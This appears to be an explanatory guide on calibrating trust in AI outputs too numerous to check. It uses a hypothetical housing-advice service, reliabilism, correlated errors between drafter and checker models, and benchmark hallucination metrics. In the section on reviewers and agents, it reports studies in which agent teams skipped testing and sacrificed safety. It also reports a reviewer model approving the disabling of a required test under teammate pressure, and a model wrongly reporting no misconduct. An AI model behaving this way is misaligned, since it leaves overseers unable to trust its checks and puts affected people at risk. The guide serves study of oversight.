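# How to calibrate trust in AI outputs you cannot check one by one

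## What calibrated trust means when single answers cannot be checked

Trust in an AI system is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is for the task. Engineers and psychologists developed the idea for autopilots, ships' navigation and factory controls. Calibrating trust is harder for people who use AI to write, summarise or advise, because they receive far more output than they can check.

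A hypothetical housing-advice service uses an AI system to answer 1,000 questions from tenants a month. The staff can check 50 of the answers, and about 4% of all the answers, or about 40 a month, are wrong. If the staff pick their 50 at random and catch every error among them, they find two a month on average. The other 950 answers reach tenants unchecked, and about 38 of those are wrong.

The 38 wrong answers are hard to spot because an answer with the wrong notice period has the same tone, length and layout as one with the right period. Trained readers have trouble with this too. When language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, they cited statutes that do not exist and applied real provisions to points on which they had no bearing. Yet their judgments looked formally correct at first, even to the jury, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI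 Attempting the Exam* (2025). A confident tone does not separate right answers from wrong ones either. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) counted wrong verdicts on Indian contract law that came with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Newer models presumably make fewer such errors, but the remaining ones are no easier to see. Errors in charts are sometimes visible, and the novices in *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) checked ChatGPT's work mainly when a chart looked broken.

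Real services resemble the invented one. The Centre for Homelessness Impact's *AI chatbot to offer housing advice* describes Housing Helper, a chatbot that offers guidance in over 100 languages and drafts letters to landlords and councils. Other organisations have a person check every output before it is used. According to Stanford Justice Innovation, Caddy, an assistant for advisers, drafts a reply that a supervisor edits and then approves or rejects. Housing officers who tried a UK government tool for drafting housing plans had to review and approve everything before use, according to MHCLG Digital's *Cutting admin not corners* (2026). Checking every output works only while reviewers can keep up, and the invented service produces far more answers than they could check.

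### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary predates generative AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse means relying on automation too much, so that people monitor it badly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse means neglecting automation that could help. False alarms commonly cause disuse, and they often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without regard for its effect on the people who work with it, leaving them whatever tasks remain. If a manager gives a team 1,000 AI answers a month and time to check only 50, that decision largely limits which errors the team can catch, however careful its members are.

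Seven years later Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, asked what part trust plays in misuse and disuse. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, call this the most common definition in research on trust in AI. In their experiment with 1,485 participants, answers to a popular trust questionnaire fitted two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, better than a single scale, so someone may well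 think an assistant capable and still be wary of it.

Trust in an AI system is a user's expectation that it will do what they need, even though they cannot be certain it will. The system is everything that shapes the output a user receives: the model, its instructions, tools and data, automatic checks, human review and updates. An output is a single answer, summary, piece of code or completed task.

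Reliance means acting on an output instead of on one's own judgement or another source. Lee and See distinguished it from trust because behaviour also depends on other things, such as workload and self-confidence. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a housing adviser with a full waiting room may send an AI answer she doubts. Anyone who infers from this that she trusts the AI will choose the wrong remedy, such as warning her about AI errors, when the cause is her workload.

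Over-reliance means relying on a system more than its reliability and the stakes justify, and under-reliance means relying on it less than they justify. The stakes matter because an error rate of 4% may be fine for answers about opening hours but far too high for answers about the deadline to contest an eviction. Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

Many papers use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" more narrowly. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research review for Microsoft, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu say that a user over-relies by accepting a wrong output and under-relies by rejecting a right one. "Wrong acceptance" and "wrong rejection" are clearer names for these single events, because one bad outcome does not prove a bad policy. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, illustrate this with two identical loan applications.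 The AI system gives the same favourable advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the bank was right to follow the advice once and wrong the other time, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

Fok and Weld instead judge reliance by whether the AI could be expected, beforehand, to do better than the person alone. Suppose the housing adviser would get ten questions in 100 wrong unaided. By this test, she is right to pass on answers from a system that gets four in 100 wrong, even when one of those answers is wrong. But the test compares the system only with the adviser. She may still be relying on it too much if a specialist down the corridor knows the answer and a mistake would make the tenant lose their home.

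### The error rate and the single answer

People who ask whether they can trust an AI answer may want to know how often the system is right, or whether the answer in front of them is right. The first question is about the system's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong for a stated kind of task and period. Answering the second takes discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. A person can know the error rate exactly and still be unable to tell which outputs are wrong.

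If the adviser knows the 4% error rate exactly, her trust in the system as a whole matches its reliability. But she can conclude only that each answer has a 96% chance of being right, and she concludes the same about the 40 wrong ones she gets each month. If she accepts everything, she accepts all 40. If she instead rejects 4% of the answers by feel, and her feel is no better than chance, the 40 she rejects will include 1.6 wrong ones on average. She will have rejected about 38 good answers and still sent about 38 bad ones, which is worse than accepting everything. If she could tell right answers from wrong ones perfectly, she would also reject 40, but she would make no mistakes.

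The service can still use the error rate to work out how many tenants will get wrong advice and decide whether that number is acceptable. When people hand work over entirely, the error rate is the main evidence they have for deciding whether to trust the system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) distinguishes tasks such as decision support, where users decide case by case how much to rely on a system, from tasks such as autonomous driving, where they must trust the whole system or not use it. The 950 unchecked answers are a task of the second kind, even if the service thinks of its AI as an assistant.

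Impressions from daily use are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. In experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, the systems' accuracy never changed, but participants who used one that detected objects in images thought it was getting worse, and those who used one that sorted texts by topic thought it was getting better.

A user can better judge a single answer by looking at the system's accuracy on a narrower kind of task. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it differs between the parts of a machine according to what each can do, and temporally specific when it changes as capability changes from moment to moment. The accuracy of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's AI assistant, rose from 76% to 90% across all topics, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. An answer counted as accurate only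 if it fully met official content standards. But the magazine Tax Adviser reports that the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group found lower reliability in its own, more limited tests on tax questions. Because the 90% covers all topics, it is the wrong figure for a pensioner to use when judging an answer about tax.

However narrow a category of answers is, it will usually contain both right and wrong ones. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) observe that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a specific case. Its users may not notice when it starts to fail.

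### Why outputs go unchecked

Some people choose not to check AI outputs, and others find it hard to. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and asked what kept them from thinking critically about it. In their free-text answers, 83 described trusting and relying on the tool, 55 called the task trivial, and 11 considered checking someone else's job, including a marketing writer who left verification to another part of the team. Other respondents faced obstacles: 58 had trouble inspecting the answers, for instance because they did not know the subject, and 44 lacked time. Respondents volunteered these reasons, so the counts reflect what came to mind and probably understate how common each reason is.

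Lack of expertise is the hardest obstacle to checking an answer, since it is often why the person asked. Tax Adviser describes an answer from GOV.UK Chat that might have been correct in some circumstances but overlooked that entitlement depended on total taxable income, not pension income alone. A user who knew enough to notice the omission would have had little need to ask. Professionals have the same problem outside their own field. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) reports that programmers at hackathons could not reliably judge AI output in domains they did not fully understand.

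Some of those programmers preferred to take AI-written code in pieces small enough to review, but under deadline pressure they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. A sales representative in Lee and colleagues' survey had a daily quota and used AI to save time, and so had little time to think about the result.

Volume is a separate difficulty because even an expert with the whole day free can have too much to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not grow when AI agents produce more code, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once material persistently exceeds the capacity to review it. If the housing service doubles its output to 2,000 answers with the same staff, the checked share falls from 5% to 2.5%. A private user who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day and looks up one answer also checks 5%. An extreme case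 arose in mathematics in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model at once. The company withdrew three within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That count covers only the first day's withdrawals, so it does not give an error rate for the manuscripts.

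Some AI outputs can't be checked against a known answer. Passi and colleagues note that most if not all studies of appropriate reliance assume a ground truth (a correct answer known in advance) and treat every output as fully right or fully wrong. Generative AI outputs often fit neither assumption. For example, a tenant who asks whether to accept a landlord's settlement offer may get advice that is partly sensible, and can't look up the correct answer in a reference book.

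In other cases, the correct answer becomes known only later. A bank learns whether a loan was sound when the borrower repays or defaults. A tenant who acts on a wrong deadline may learn of the mistake from a court months later, and the housing service may never hear of it. A lack of complaints from tenants is therefore weak evidence that the answers were right.

### What a better interface can change

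A better interface can help most with the time it takes to check an answer. Fok and Weld use the example of a maze. If an AI system only states that a path to the exit exists, the user has to solve the maze to check it, but if it draws the path, the user can follow the line in seconds. Similarly, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source lets the user quickly check the answer to a simple factual question. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared such aids in a tool that extracts data from documents. Retrieved passages and explanations by a language model both let people judge answers quickly, but people became less likely to detect errors with the explanations.

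An interface can only partly make up for a user's lack of expertise. Fok and Weld draw on research on group decisions for the conditions under which one person can demonstrate to another that an answer is correct. These include having enough information to settle the question and a listener who knows enough to recognise a solution. An interface can put the relevant housing rule next to the answer, but the tenant may still miss an exception two paragraphs further down.

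Faster checking only partly solves the problem of having too many answers to check. If a new layout halves the time per check, the staff can check 100 of the 1,000 answers instead of 50, but the other 900 still go out with about 36 errors among them. To check all 1,000, the staff would need to work at twenty times their original speed. If they can't, the service must hire people, produce fewer answers or accept that most go unchecked.

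No interface can supply a ground truth that does not exist or make a court decide sooner. The service can shorten the wait by calling some tenants back to ask what happened, but that also takes staff time.

The service first finds out what the system consists of and where its errors arise. It then sets a starting level of trust from published evidence and corrects it using a random sample of its own answers. Uncertainty signals, explanations and sources may help to pick out the wrong answers among the rest. The service can then decide what to accept, check or refuse. It can also correct over-reliance and under-reliance among its staff and users, and test whether their reliance has become appropriate.

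## Find out what the system consists of and where its errors arise

The invented housing service's wrong answers have different causes. One answer gives the wrong notice period because the search tool found a repealed rule, and another because the model misread the current rule. Better search would prevent only the first error. The service therefore lists the parts that shape an answer and asks how the answer changes when each one fails.

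A tenant's question goes to a search tool, which retrieves passages from a collection of housing rules. A language model drafts an answer from those passages, following standing instructions. A second model, the checker, reads the draft and either blocks it or lets it through. Staff read 50 of the 1,000 answers the checker lets through each month. Occasionally the supplier updates the models, and someone at the service edits the instructions or the rules.

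| Part | How it can fail | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The search tool returns a repealed rule, or the rule for another kind of tenancy | The model writes a fluent answer from the wrong rule |
| Drafting | The model leaves out an exception or miscounts a deadline | The answer cites the right source and still misleads |
| Automatic check | The checker passes a wrong draft or blocks a right one | The tenant gets a wrong answer, or waits for one |
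| Human review | Staff read too few answers, or approve them without reading | The error goes out with the service's approval |
| Updates | A new model or an edited instruction changes any part above | The old error rate no longer applies |

Failures do the most harm when the next part of the system carries on as usual. If the search tool returns the wrong rule, the tenant gets an answer that looks like any other, whereas if the tool goes offline, the tenant gets an error message and asks a person. The service can test how its system reacts by breaking a part on purpose. For example, it can remove a rule from a test copy of the collection, ask a question that needs the rule, and see whether the system declines to answer or makes something up.

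Any such list will have gaps. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) describes a rescue robot for investigating hazards such as dirty bombs. Its AI components come from communities with an unknown number of developers, possibly hundreds, and nobody knows how well each of them tested their work. A housing service that buys its system will have similar gaps, which it can mark as unknown and ask the supplier about.

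Someone who uses a chatbot at home needs only a short version of the list. They can ask whether the chatbot searched the web or relied on its training and, if it searched, whether the linked page is current and applies to their country. Usually no one else has reviewed the answer, so only the user can catch its mistakes.

### How the errors add up

Suppose the search tool finds the right rule for 95% of questions, and the model drafts a right answer 97% of the time when it has the right rule. Suppose also that a draft based on the wrong rule is always wrong. Then 0.95 × 0.97 = 92.15% of drafts are right and 7.85% are wrong. Of every 1,000 drafts, an average of 50 are wrong because of search failures and 28.5 because of drafting mistakes. Halving the search failures would cut the wrong drafts to 5.4%, while halving the drafting mistakes would cut them only to 6.4%.

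The checker blocks some of the wrong drafts and 5% of the right ones. How much it helps depends on the share of wrong drafts it blocks.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Checker blocks 60% of wrong drafts | Checker blocks 20% of wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts blocked | 47.1 | 15.7 |
| Right drafts blocked | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| Answers delivered | 906.8 | 938.2 |
| Wrong answers delivered | 31.4 | 62.8 |
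| Error rate of delivered answers | 3.5% | 6.7% |

With the better checker, the estimated error rate is slightly below the service's actual rate of about 4%. The estimate would be too low if the list left out a source of errors, such as questions the system misunderstands.

Tenants cannot tell which of the two checkers the service uses, because the answers look the same. A manager might even prefer the weaker one because it blocks 62 drafts per 1,000 instead of 93, which could look like better drafting. Staff who read 50 random answers would find an average of 1.7 wrong ones with the better checker and 3.3 with the weaker, a difference that chance can easily hide in a single month.

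To measure directly how well the checker catches errors, the service needs wrong drafts collected before the check. Errors staff find in delivered answers won't work for this, because the checker has already passed all of them.

The error rate also depends on what happens to the blocked drafts. Even the better checker blocks 93, more than the staff can read. Some systems might instead redraft an answer until the checker accepts it. But if the search tool returns the same wrong rule each time, every new draft will be wrong too, and a checker that misses 40% of wrong drafts will eventually pass one. If all the wrong drafts have this cause, a wrong answer will eventually get through in every case, and the error rate will return to 7.85%.

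### Why a checker misses the drafter's errors

A checker may block only 20% of wrong drafts because it tends to make the same mistakes as the drafter. If both models learned an outdated notice period from the same web pages, the drafter will write it and the checker won't flag it.

Language models share many errors of this kind, including in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

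Known relationships between models explain some of this overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Meta models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.87% of theirs. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. If a service upgrades both its drafter and its checker, it may therefore get fewer errors, but the checker may catch a smaller share of them.

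How often two models fail together depends on their error rates and on how strongly their errors correlate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that judge the same false claims:

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and 0.5% of false claims get past both models. If the weaker model also accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, 5% get past both, and the weaker model catches none of the better one's errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between models' written verdicts. At that correlation,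 2.1% of false claims would get past both models, about four times as many as if their errors were independent.

Buying the checker from a different company may do little to stop both models from making the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights, using classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a service should care more about a checker's accuracy on housing questions than about who made it. The models in these tests judged fixed claims. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may correlate even more when one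 model judges another's drafts.

They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The service asks both models whether the notice period is at least two months, and separately whether it is shorter than two months. A model that says yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them, and if both models do so, they share an error. The test misses the shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so passing it is only weak evidence that they share no errors.

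Giving the checker information that the drafter lacked is more promising. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that gains must come from better individual models or from grounding, which means tying answers to source texts. But a checker that only compares the draft with the retrieved passages will approve it if it matches them, even when they contain the wrong rule. In the invented service, such a checker could catch at most the 28.5 drafting errors, or 36% of the wrong drafts. To block 60%, a checker would have to look up the rule itself.

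### Whether more reviewers and agents help

Adding AI reviewers provides less independent information than you might expect from their number. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

Adding AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, can even reduce the amount of checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000.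 The agents could not meet both, so they had to choose how much safety to give up.

The teams gave up more than single models did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, software built by a team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than software the model built alone. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. So a buyer can't predict how a team will do on one task from how the model behaves alone or how a team did on another task.

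To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Teams tested the finished software on real data less often, so they discovered fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to try to fix those they did discover. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own assignments. Single agents led teams by an average of 24 points across the models. The lead shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

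Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a safety specification for everyone, and one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole product and could change any file.

These tasks measured a choice between safety and cost, so the numbers do not apply to factual errors in housing advice. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the results less well for the news recommender than for sepsis. But an advice service can easily have the same problem. If one agent retrieves rules, another drafts and a third checks the wording, none of them is responsible for checking whether the finished answer fits the tenant's situation. The service should give that job to one agent or person.

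A reviewer can also become more likely to approve a request it should refuse when more teammates back it. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a teammate asked Claude Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required software test. It approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more backed the request. With fifteen neutral teammates it approved in 8%, so the pressure had more effect than the size of the team. Models also differed in how thoroughly they checked large teams for misconduct. With sixteen teammates, a model called Argon wrongly reported no misconduct in 6% of runs, while Astra and Sol read all sixteen logs every time.

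### Changes that nobody announces

A list of the system's parts can go out of date. If the supplier replaces the checker's model and the new one blocks 20% of wrong drafts instead of 60%, the service's error rate nearly doubles without any visible change in the answers. An edit to the instructions can also increase errors. For instance, a request for shorter answers may lead the model to leave out exceptions.

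A part that worked well in one system may fail in another. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused software from Ariane 4 without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path. A velocity reading exceeded the largest number the software could store, and the rocket destroyed itself after about 37 seconds of flight.

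Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, count version records and notices to users among the signs that people and an AI system form a reliable process together. The housing service can ask its supplier for such notices, but it should not depend on them. It can record the version of the model, instructions and rules with every answer. It can also ask the system a fixed set of questions with known answers each week and investigate any sudden change. A private user can do the same with two or three questions from a field they know well.

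### Why facts about a process bear on a single answer

The philosophical theory of process reliabilism connects facts about search tools and checkers to whether an adviser has reason to believe a single answer. According to the theory, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as ordinary eyesight or memory, rather than guesswork or wishful thinking. The process need not be perfect. Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, though it must be well above half, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still calls reliabilism one of the leading theories of justification, while acknowledging well-known problems.

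Goldman added a second principle for reasoning, which starts from beliefs a person already has. Good reasoning is only conditionally reliable, meaning that it leads to justified beliefs if the starting beliefs are justified. Drafting in the housing service is also conditionally reliable. The model is right 97% of the time when given the right rule, but that figure does not cover answers for which the search tool found the wrong rule.

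Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to follow. They quote Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes the next cup more likely to be good, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck. In their version, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable.

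They also demand something that Goldman did not. Someone who relies on a method must be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program computes its mathematical model correctly and whether its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models have in common
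- the record of past successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

For language models the second source is weaker than it looks, because 15 models that agree may all be repeating the same mistake.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extended the theory to machine learning and sorted the reasons, which he calls reliability indicators, into three types. The first is technical performance, such as low error rates and sound testing. The second is whether the system builds in the knowledge of its field. The third is whether the relevant communities have debated, tested and replicated its results. To show why the second type is needed, Durán cites a 2016 neural network that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from ID photos, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. He argues that nobody was justified in believing its verdicts, because it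 used none of what researchers know about crime and how societies define it. For the housing service, one could ask how often the answers are wrong, whether the system distinguishes the kinds of tenancy that the law does, and whether housing lawyers can inspect and dispute its answers.

Durán leaves open how to weigh conflicting indicators. A measured error rate on the service's own questions should normally count for more than a list of good practices. The practices matter most when no measurement exists yet, for instance in the week after an update.

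The process also includes the person who reads the output. Schmidt and Blatt imagine a robot's display that reads "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will look again. The same display can therefore make for a reliable process with one reader and an unreliable one with another. Likewise, an adviser who knows the exceptions can safely use an answer that may mislead a tenant. Schmidt and Blatt argue that how reliable the process must be depends on what is morally at stake.

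The philosopher Paul Humphreys goes further, holding that a single egregious error can be enough to stop calling a system reliable, however rare such errors are. Durán replies that such serious errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. On this view, if a tenant is evicted after wrong advice, the service should review its list of parts, even if the monthly error rate has not changed.

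### Which process an answer belongs to

Reliabilism has long faced the generality problem. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. Her belief comes from eyesight, which is fairly reliable. It also comes from recognising typical maple leaves, which is more reliable, and from identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, a pane of glass), which is generally unreliable. All these descriptions are true of the same event, so reliabilists have to specify which one decides whether her belief is justified. Conee and Feldman reject answers based on common sense, science and context, and call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

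The housing adviser has the same problem. Suppose that 4% of all answers are wrong, but the error rate is 10% for answers about eviction and 25% for answers about evicting lodgers. An answer to a lodger facing eviction belongs to all three groups. The adviser could keep narrowing the group until it contains only this answer, but then the error rate is either 0% or 100%, and she can't know which without checking it.

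The service can choose sensible categories without solving the philosophical problem. It can define them before it knows which answers are wrong, using features staff can see when an answer arrives, such as the topic and the type of tenancy. It then uses the narrowest category in which it has checked enough answers to estimate the error rate. This fits Durán's view that a system may be reliable in only one setting. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which succeeded in the United States but matched the advice of local doctors in only a fraction of cases in South Korea and Denmark.

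Conee and Feldman would probably object that this rule makes justification depend on what the adviser knows, whereas reliabilism was supposed to make it depend on the process. That is a fair criticism of the rule as a theory of justification. But the adviser can act only on an error rate she can find out, so the rule is still the best one available to her.

### Whether the user must understand how the answer came about

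The second objection is that a good track record is not enough, and that a person must also understand how an output came about. Its best-known illustration is Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence of it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Most people would say that he is not justified in believing this, even though the belief comes from a reliable process. A tenant who believes a chatbot without knowing anything about its record is in much the same position, even if the chatbot is excellent.

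According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman later replied that people judge beliefs by mental lists of processes they consider good or bad. Clairvoyance resembles things on the bad list, so Norman's belief seems unjustified even though his power is reliable in the story. This explains the intuition but gives the tenant no guidance. Durán and Formanek's demand for reasons is more useful. If Norman had recorded 200 of his visions and found all of them true, he would have had a good reason to believe the next one, even without knowing how clairvoyance works. He lacked that kind of evidence about the process behind his belief, and the tenant can get it for the model without following the model's computations.

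Understanding how a system computes its output also doesn't guarantee that believing the output is justified. The designers of the criminal-face network could identify the facial features that led to a verdict. Durán argues that this explained how the network reached its result but gave them no reason to think that the person was a criminal.

The objection still partly holds where people owe each other reasons. Schmidt and Blatt doubt that reliability can replace explanation in every sensitive case. An adviser who defends a tenant in court has to name the rule that protects the tenant, and the judge will not accept a 96% success rate instead. But the adviser needs to understand only the legal grounds for the answer, which she can look up, not how the model works.

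Most users cannot gather evidence about a system's reliability themselves. Schmidt and Blatt expect them to rely mainly on certification, which requires industry standards and institutions that can apply them.

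## Set a starting level of trust from published evidence

Before the hypothetical housing service has checked any of its system's answers, it can estimate their error rate only from published evidence. It needs this estimate early, for instance to decide whether the system should answer questions about eviction in its first month.

The most useful published evidence is a test of the same product on similar questions, because it measures the whole system and not only the model. GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy is one example, although the government's own digital service reported it. Independent benchmarks, in which an outside organisation puts a fixed set of questions to many models, are the next most useful. They usually cover only the model, but the organisation has less reason to pick flattering questions. Developers' own reports rank lower because developers choose which results to publish,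 even though they know their models best.

This order applies when the tests are about equally close to the service's own work. A developer's test on tenants' questions would be more useful to the service than an independent test on chemistry.

A system's general reputation is the weakest evidence. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on a separate index of general ability but badly on this test, because they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Llama 3.1 405B, which scores below the leading models on many other tests, did better on this one than some models with more general ability.

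### What one benchmark measures

The company Artificial Analysis updates its AA-Omniscience results as new models appear. The original version of the test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software, with short, exact answers such as a date or a number. The models get no search tools or documents and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

Another model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted.

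If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of answers in these four groups, the benchmark's three measures are:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model did not get right, but it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong.

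In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and an index, now called the "net score", of 67. It therefore answered 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it did not get 21% right, its hallucination rate was 12/21, or about 57%, though the published figures are rounded and the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. When Fable did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more often than it declined or came close. Models often guess, partly because most tests reward a lucky guess and give no credit for admitting ignorance.

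A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of only 4%, so it answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly. But its index is not among the three highest, which means that it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, has a rate of 8%, so it too gave fewer wrong answers than Fable. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index of zero, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models in 2025, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

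To choose between a knowledgeable model and a cautious one, the housing service has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. The index gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight. The table compares Fable with a hypothetical cautious model that gets 60% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4%.

| Per 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Hypothetical cautious model |
|---|---|---|
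| Right | 790 | 600 |
| Wrong | 120 | 16 |
| Partly right or no answer | 90 | 384 |
| Index | 67 | 58 |
| Index if a wrong answer counts five times as much | 19 | 52 |

Fable scores higher on the published index, but the cautious model scores much higher if a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good. For questions about eviction, five may well be too low. But the service would also need a way to handle the 384 questions that got no full answer, and its staff can read only 50 a month.

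The hallucination rate can also hide progress. The best model in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus, had an accuracy of 36% and an index of 4.8. It was wrong on about 31% of the questions, and its hallucination rate was about 49%. Fable is wrong on 12%, but its hallucination rate is, if anything, higher, because the rate is a share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and Fable has fewer of those. The comparison is rough because the questions have changed.

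Accuracy alone can be just as misleading. In the same 2025 results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly. But Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%, so Grok 4 answered about 39% of all the questions incorrectly and GPT-5 about 49%.

### Why the figures may not transfer

Fable's 12% is a poor estimate of how often it would give a tenant wrong advice. The benchmark's makers chose questions that only an expert would be expected to answer, and tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis also removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell as a result, although the models had not changed. Many tenants ask easier questions, such as how much notice a landlord must give.

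But a tenant's question often requires more than recalling a fact. The answer may depend on when the tenancy began, whether the landlord lives in the building and what the tenant has already signed. A model can state every rule correctly and still apply the wrong one, and a test with one-line answers doesn't measure that kind of error.

The models in the benchmark also work without search tools, while the housing service's model reads retrieved rules and so should depend less on its memory. The benchmark's instructions encourage a model to decline to answer. If the service instructs the same model to always give the tenant an answer, the model will probably guess more often.

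In 2025, models from three different companies led the benchmark's six subject areas, so the housing service should look at the results for law before the overall ranking. Jackson and colleagues warn that their groupings of models by reliability may not hold for other questions.

Memorisation is less of a concern with this benchmark than it usually is. A model trained on the public questions could look more knowledgeable than it is, but it should then do worse on the private ones. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was only 0.2 points.

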